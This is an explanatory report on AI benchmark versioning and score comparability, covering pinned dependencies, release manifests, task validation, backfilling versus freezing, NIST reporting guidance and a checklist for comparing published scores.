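For example, a task might install the newest version of a data library every time it starts. Runs in January use version 2.1. Runs in June use 2.3, which has a new function that makes the task much easier. If the maintainers pin 2.3 in July, the June scores remain valid, but the January scores don't, because they come from a harder task. If the maintainers pin 2.1 instead, only the January scores remain valid.

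In this example, scores stopped being comparable when the library changed, months before anyone pinned it, and no version number reflected the change. "Reuse" is therefore safe only for runs that used the version the maintainers later pinned. Evaluators can check which version a run used if their logs or stored images show what the task installed. Otherwise, they could run one model on the affected tasks with both versions of the library.

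Regrading the old outputs is enough if only the verifier uses the dependency, but the old runs may need repeating if the agent uses it. Pinning can also make a fault permanent. For example, pinning the newer copy of jq in the container for the 2019 bug would have preserved a task with nothing left to fix.

A safer rule would be to raise the first part of the version number by default, and to raise the third part instead only if the maintainers can show that the published scores used the pinned version.

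### Release manifests

A single version number is harder to maintain when an environment has many parts. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark with 108 long desktop tasks and 31 self-hosted websites that copy services such as email, banking and team chat. Live sites block automated visitors, can't be reset and change their layout, which broke some of the original OSWorld's tasks. In the new version, the evaluator loads a file with each site's starting state, such as the messages in an inbox. At the end, the verifier reads the final state and any files the agent uploaded.

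All of these parts have to match. Suppose the developers rename a field in the stored data of the expense-claim website. A verifier that still looks for the old name will fail every agent, even though the task list and its hash are unchanged. OSWorld 2.0's release manifests guard against this by specifying which task data, websites, code and machine images belong to each release, so citing the release identifies all four.

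A manifest doesn't cover everything that can change. Agents in OSWorld 2.0 still have access to the open web. Judging models also determine 11.5% of the total score, and the benchmark supports more than one, so two evaluators can use the same release with different judges. They need to report the judge's version separately.

Because a website's final state is a single file, evaluators can also store it easily and regrade it if a later release corrects the verifier.

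### Routine validation

Maintainers can check a task without running any model. They apply the reference solution, which must pass, and then make an empty attempt, which must fail. Prime Intellect did this for several large collections of software tasks, most of them meant for training, and retried failures up to ten times to separate unreliable tests from broken ones:

| Collection | Tasks before | Tasks after | Removed |
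|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1.2% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2.5% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 14.8% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 52.5% |

The causes included broken container images, tests that needed the network, and expected outputs that had drifted. Some tasks counted as solved even though nobody had changed any code. Prime Intellect published the excluded tasks along with the rest so others can check its decisions.

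Testing the verifier with an empty attempt would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench's airline tasks. But this test would also reject a task where the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. The verifier for such a task has to check the agent's text to tell a proper refusal from an empty reply.

Unreliable tests can still get through. If a test wrongly rejects a correct solution 10% of the time, the reference solution will pass two independent checks 81% of the time. Prime Intellect also acknowledges that the method can't detect tests that require details of the original fix, because the original fix always passes its own tests.

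Finding those tests requires people or agents to solve the task in their own way. For OSWorld 2.0, two people completed each task independently, and then several leading models attempted it. Reviewers looked for loopholes and for correct solutions that the verifier rejected. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route, a verifier that checks only the stops would also accept a driving route. This kind of review takes a lot of time. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, so two people would need something like 350 hours combined to complete all 108.

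The automatic check takes far fewer resources, so maintainers can repeat it every month. If a reference solution passes in January but fails in June with the same benchmark files, something outside those files has probably changed. Regular checks might have caught some of the nine Terminal-Bench tasks that drifted before version 2.1. They would miss a change that makes a task easier, because the reference solution would still pass.

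### A longer time limit on MLE-bench

Inspect Evals uses MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions for agents, to show how an ordinary software update can make a comparison invalid. A user tests GPT-4o, which produces a valid submission in 90.9% of the competitions. The user then upgrades the Inspect Evals package and tests GPT-5, which reaches 95.5%.

The upgrade had replaced version 3-A of the evaluation with 4-B. According to the changelog, the maintainers raised the time limit to six minutes per sample on February 26, 2026, and made the processor and memory settings configurable. The longer limit could explain some or all of GPT-5's higher score. Each log records N, the number in the version, so a user comparing the two logs will see that it changed from 3 to 4.

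Inspect Evals then gives scores for both models on both versions, with a warning that the numbers are only illustrative:

| | Version 3-A | Version 4-B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% |

The apparent gain of 4.6 points shrinks to 3.5 if both models run on the new version and to 3.1 if both run on the old one. The scores have standard errors of 4 to 7 points, so even the 4.6-point gain could be noise.

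Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* gives another example, in which GPT-4o won a medal in 18.2% of the competitions on version 3-A and 31.8% on 4-B. The guide attributes the difference to 4-B's longer time limit. That is plausible, but the percentages correspond to only four and seven medals in 22 competitions. Even if GPT-4o won three new medals and lost none, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

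A matching N in two logs is not enough to make their results comparable, although the same guide says it is. Two users running version 4-B can choose different amounts of memory, which the version number doesn't show. They might also use different harnesses, or a hosted model that has changed between their runs. A different N is still a good reason to doubt a comparison.

### Backfilling and freezing

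Inspect Evals offers two remedies, backfilling and freezing. In the MLE-bench example, backfilling means rerunning GPT-4o on version 4-B, and freezing means running GPT-5 on version 3-A.

Backfilling requires more evaluations as the number of old models or revisions grows. An evaluator who tracks ten older models through three breaking revisions a year has to run 30 extra evaluations. The benefit is that all the models run on the version with the fewest known faults.

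Freezing a benchmark at one version requires only one run for each new model, or two if the evaluator also wants a score on the current version. But the frozen version keeps faults that the maintainers have corrected in later ones, and its samples have had more time to leak into training data. Freezing may be acceptable for a few months at a company that compares each release with the last one, but it seems a poor choice for a public leaderboard that runs for years.

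To freeze an evaluation at version 3-A, a user finds the commit that introduced 4-B in the changelog or Git history, installs the commit before it, and checks that the software reports the right version. This restores the evaluation's code but not any websites, packages or hosted judging models that have changed since, so even a frozen evaluation can drift.

Evaluators can't backfill once the provider has withdrawn the old model, a problem that Inspect Evals' guide to comparing results doesn't discuss. Freezing is then the only way to test both models on the same version. If the old version no longer works either, an evaluator can run a third model on both versions to estimate roughly how much the revision changed scores. This is a weak substitute because revisions affect models differently, as the repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 did.

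It is better to act before a model becomes unavailable, as METR did with two of its models. When a provider announces a model's retirement, evaluators can run that model on the current benchmark version and keep the outputs in case a later release changes the verifier.

Most evaluators probably need to rerun only the direct predecessor of each new model and one or two strong competitors on a new benchmark version. They could leave the other old scores on display under the version that produced them.

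### What NIST asks evaluators to report

The main US government guidance on this subject is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which is voluntary. CAISI released it as an initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until March 31, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. That draft seems to be the latest version, since international guidance published in July still links to it.

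Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft practice by practice. The parts that matter most for comparing scores ask evaluators to:

- document the settings of the evaluation, including the number of trials per item
- track results over time
- quantify the uncertainty of the scores
- share details and data, and consider publishing results for each item as well as totals
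- qualify their claims

The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and treats internet access during a test as an especially consequential choice.

The wording on item-level results is too weak, because paired tests and comparisons on shared tasks both need them. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models. They want to require repeated runs, and they ask evaluators to report how much each task's result varies between runs.

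The July guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It separates how a model produces its outputs from how evaluators grade them. Grading should be the same for all the models in a comparison, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. By this standard, evaluators who correct a verifier must regrade the old outputs before comparing scores. The guidance leaves most questions specific to agents to other documents.

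It also recommends that evaluators who refine their procedure record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Neither Terminal-Bench's scheme nor Inspect Evals' calls for recording the effect. A changelog entry with the old and new scores of two or three models would help readers much more than a new version number alone, and maintainers have often already run those models to test the change.

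### Written rules and actual practice

Inspect Evals asks contributors to raise N after any bug fix that affects results, but a contributor may not realize that a fix does so and may leave N unchanged. Outsiders could check for this by grading the same stored outputs with two revisions that have the same N. If a verdict changes and the grader is deterministic, someone probably should have raised N.

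*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about what evaluators report. It covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic item needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the limit on output length. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers' records contained none of these details and the outside parties' contained 16.6%. The records come from shared databases and automatic extraction, so some of the missing details may appear in the original reports, but the gap is so wide that this probably explains only part of it. The finding agrees with the much smaller audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi.

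Reuel and colleagues could rarely check one report against another, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. When several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

### Deciding whether two published scores can be compared

A reader comparing two scores can follow these steps in order. The early steps need only the published reports, while the later ones may need stored outputs or new runs.

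1. **Find out exactly what each number measures.** A reported score of 99.4% for GPT-5 on "MATH", for example, turns out to be its accuracy on the subset MATH-500. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks for research agents, also recommends stating the unit of aggregation, such as tasks or attempts. If one score is the average of five attempts and the other counts the best of five, the comparison ends here unless the individual results are available.
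2. **Compare the lists of tasks.** Prime Intellect offers a quick version of SWE-bench Verified with 468 of the 500 tasks, which leaves out the slowest ones. If the lists differ, compare the models only on the tasks they share.
3. **Compare the verifiers.** If they differ, grade the stored outputs of both models with the same one. If nobody kept the outputs, rerun the models.
4. **Compare what the models had to work with.** This includes the instructions, software, memory, time limits and network access. If any of these changed, backfill the old model or freeze the old version for the new one.
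5. **Compare the harnesses and effort settings.** If they differ, the scores can still show which product works better, but not which model does.
6. **Look for leaks.** Check whether either model could have seen the solutions in training or found them during the run, and whether anyone reviewed the logs.
7. **Compare the gap with the noise.** Use a paired test if the results for each task are available. If the claim extends to similar tasks outside the benchmark, include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

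If the reports don't contain the information for a step, it is safer to assume that the conditions differed. The comparison can still be useful when the gap between scores is very large, because even many differences in conditions may not explain all of it.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 21.1% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% on version 4.0. Comparing these scores fails at step 2 because the maintainers removed eight tasks between versions, and at step 4 because they changed the time limits. Opus 4.8 also scored 23.6% on version 4.0, and using that score avoids both problems and gives a gap of 34.6 points. GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex, so if Opus 4.8 used another harness, the gap may reflect the harnesses as well as the models.

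Even without the second score for Opus 4.8, a reader could reasonably have concluded that GPT-6 Astra was ahead. The original gap was 37 points, and no model scored on both versions had changed by more than about 11 points. If the gap had been five points, the revision alone could have determined which model scored higher.
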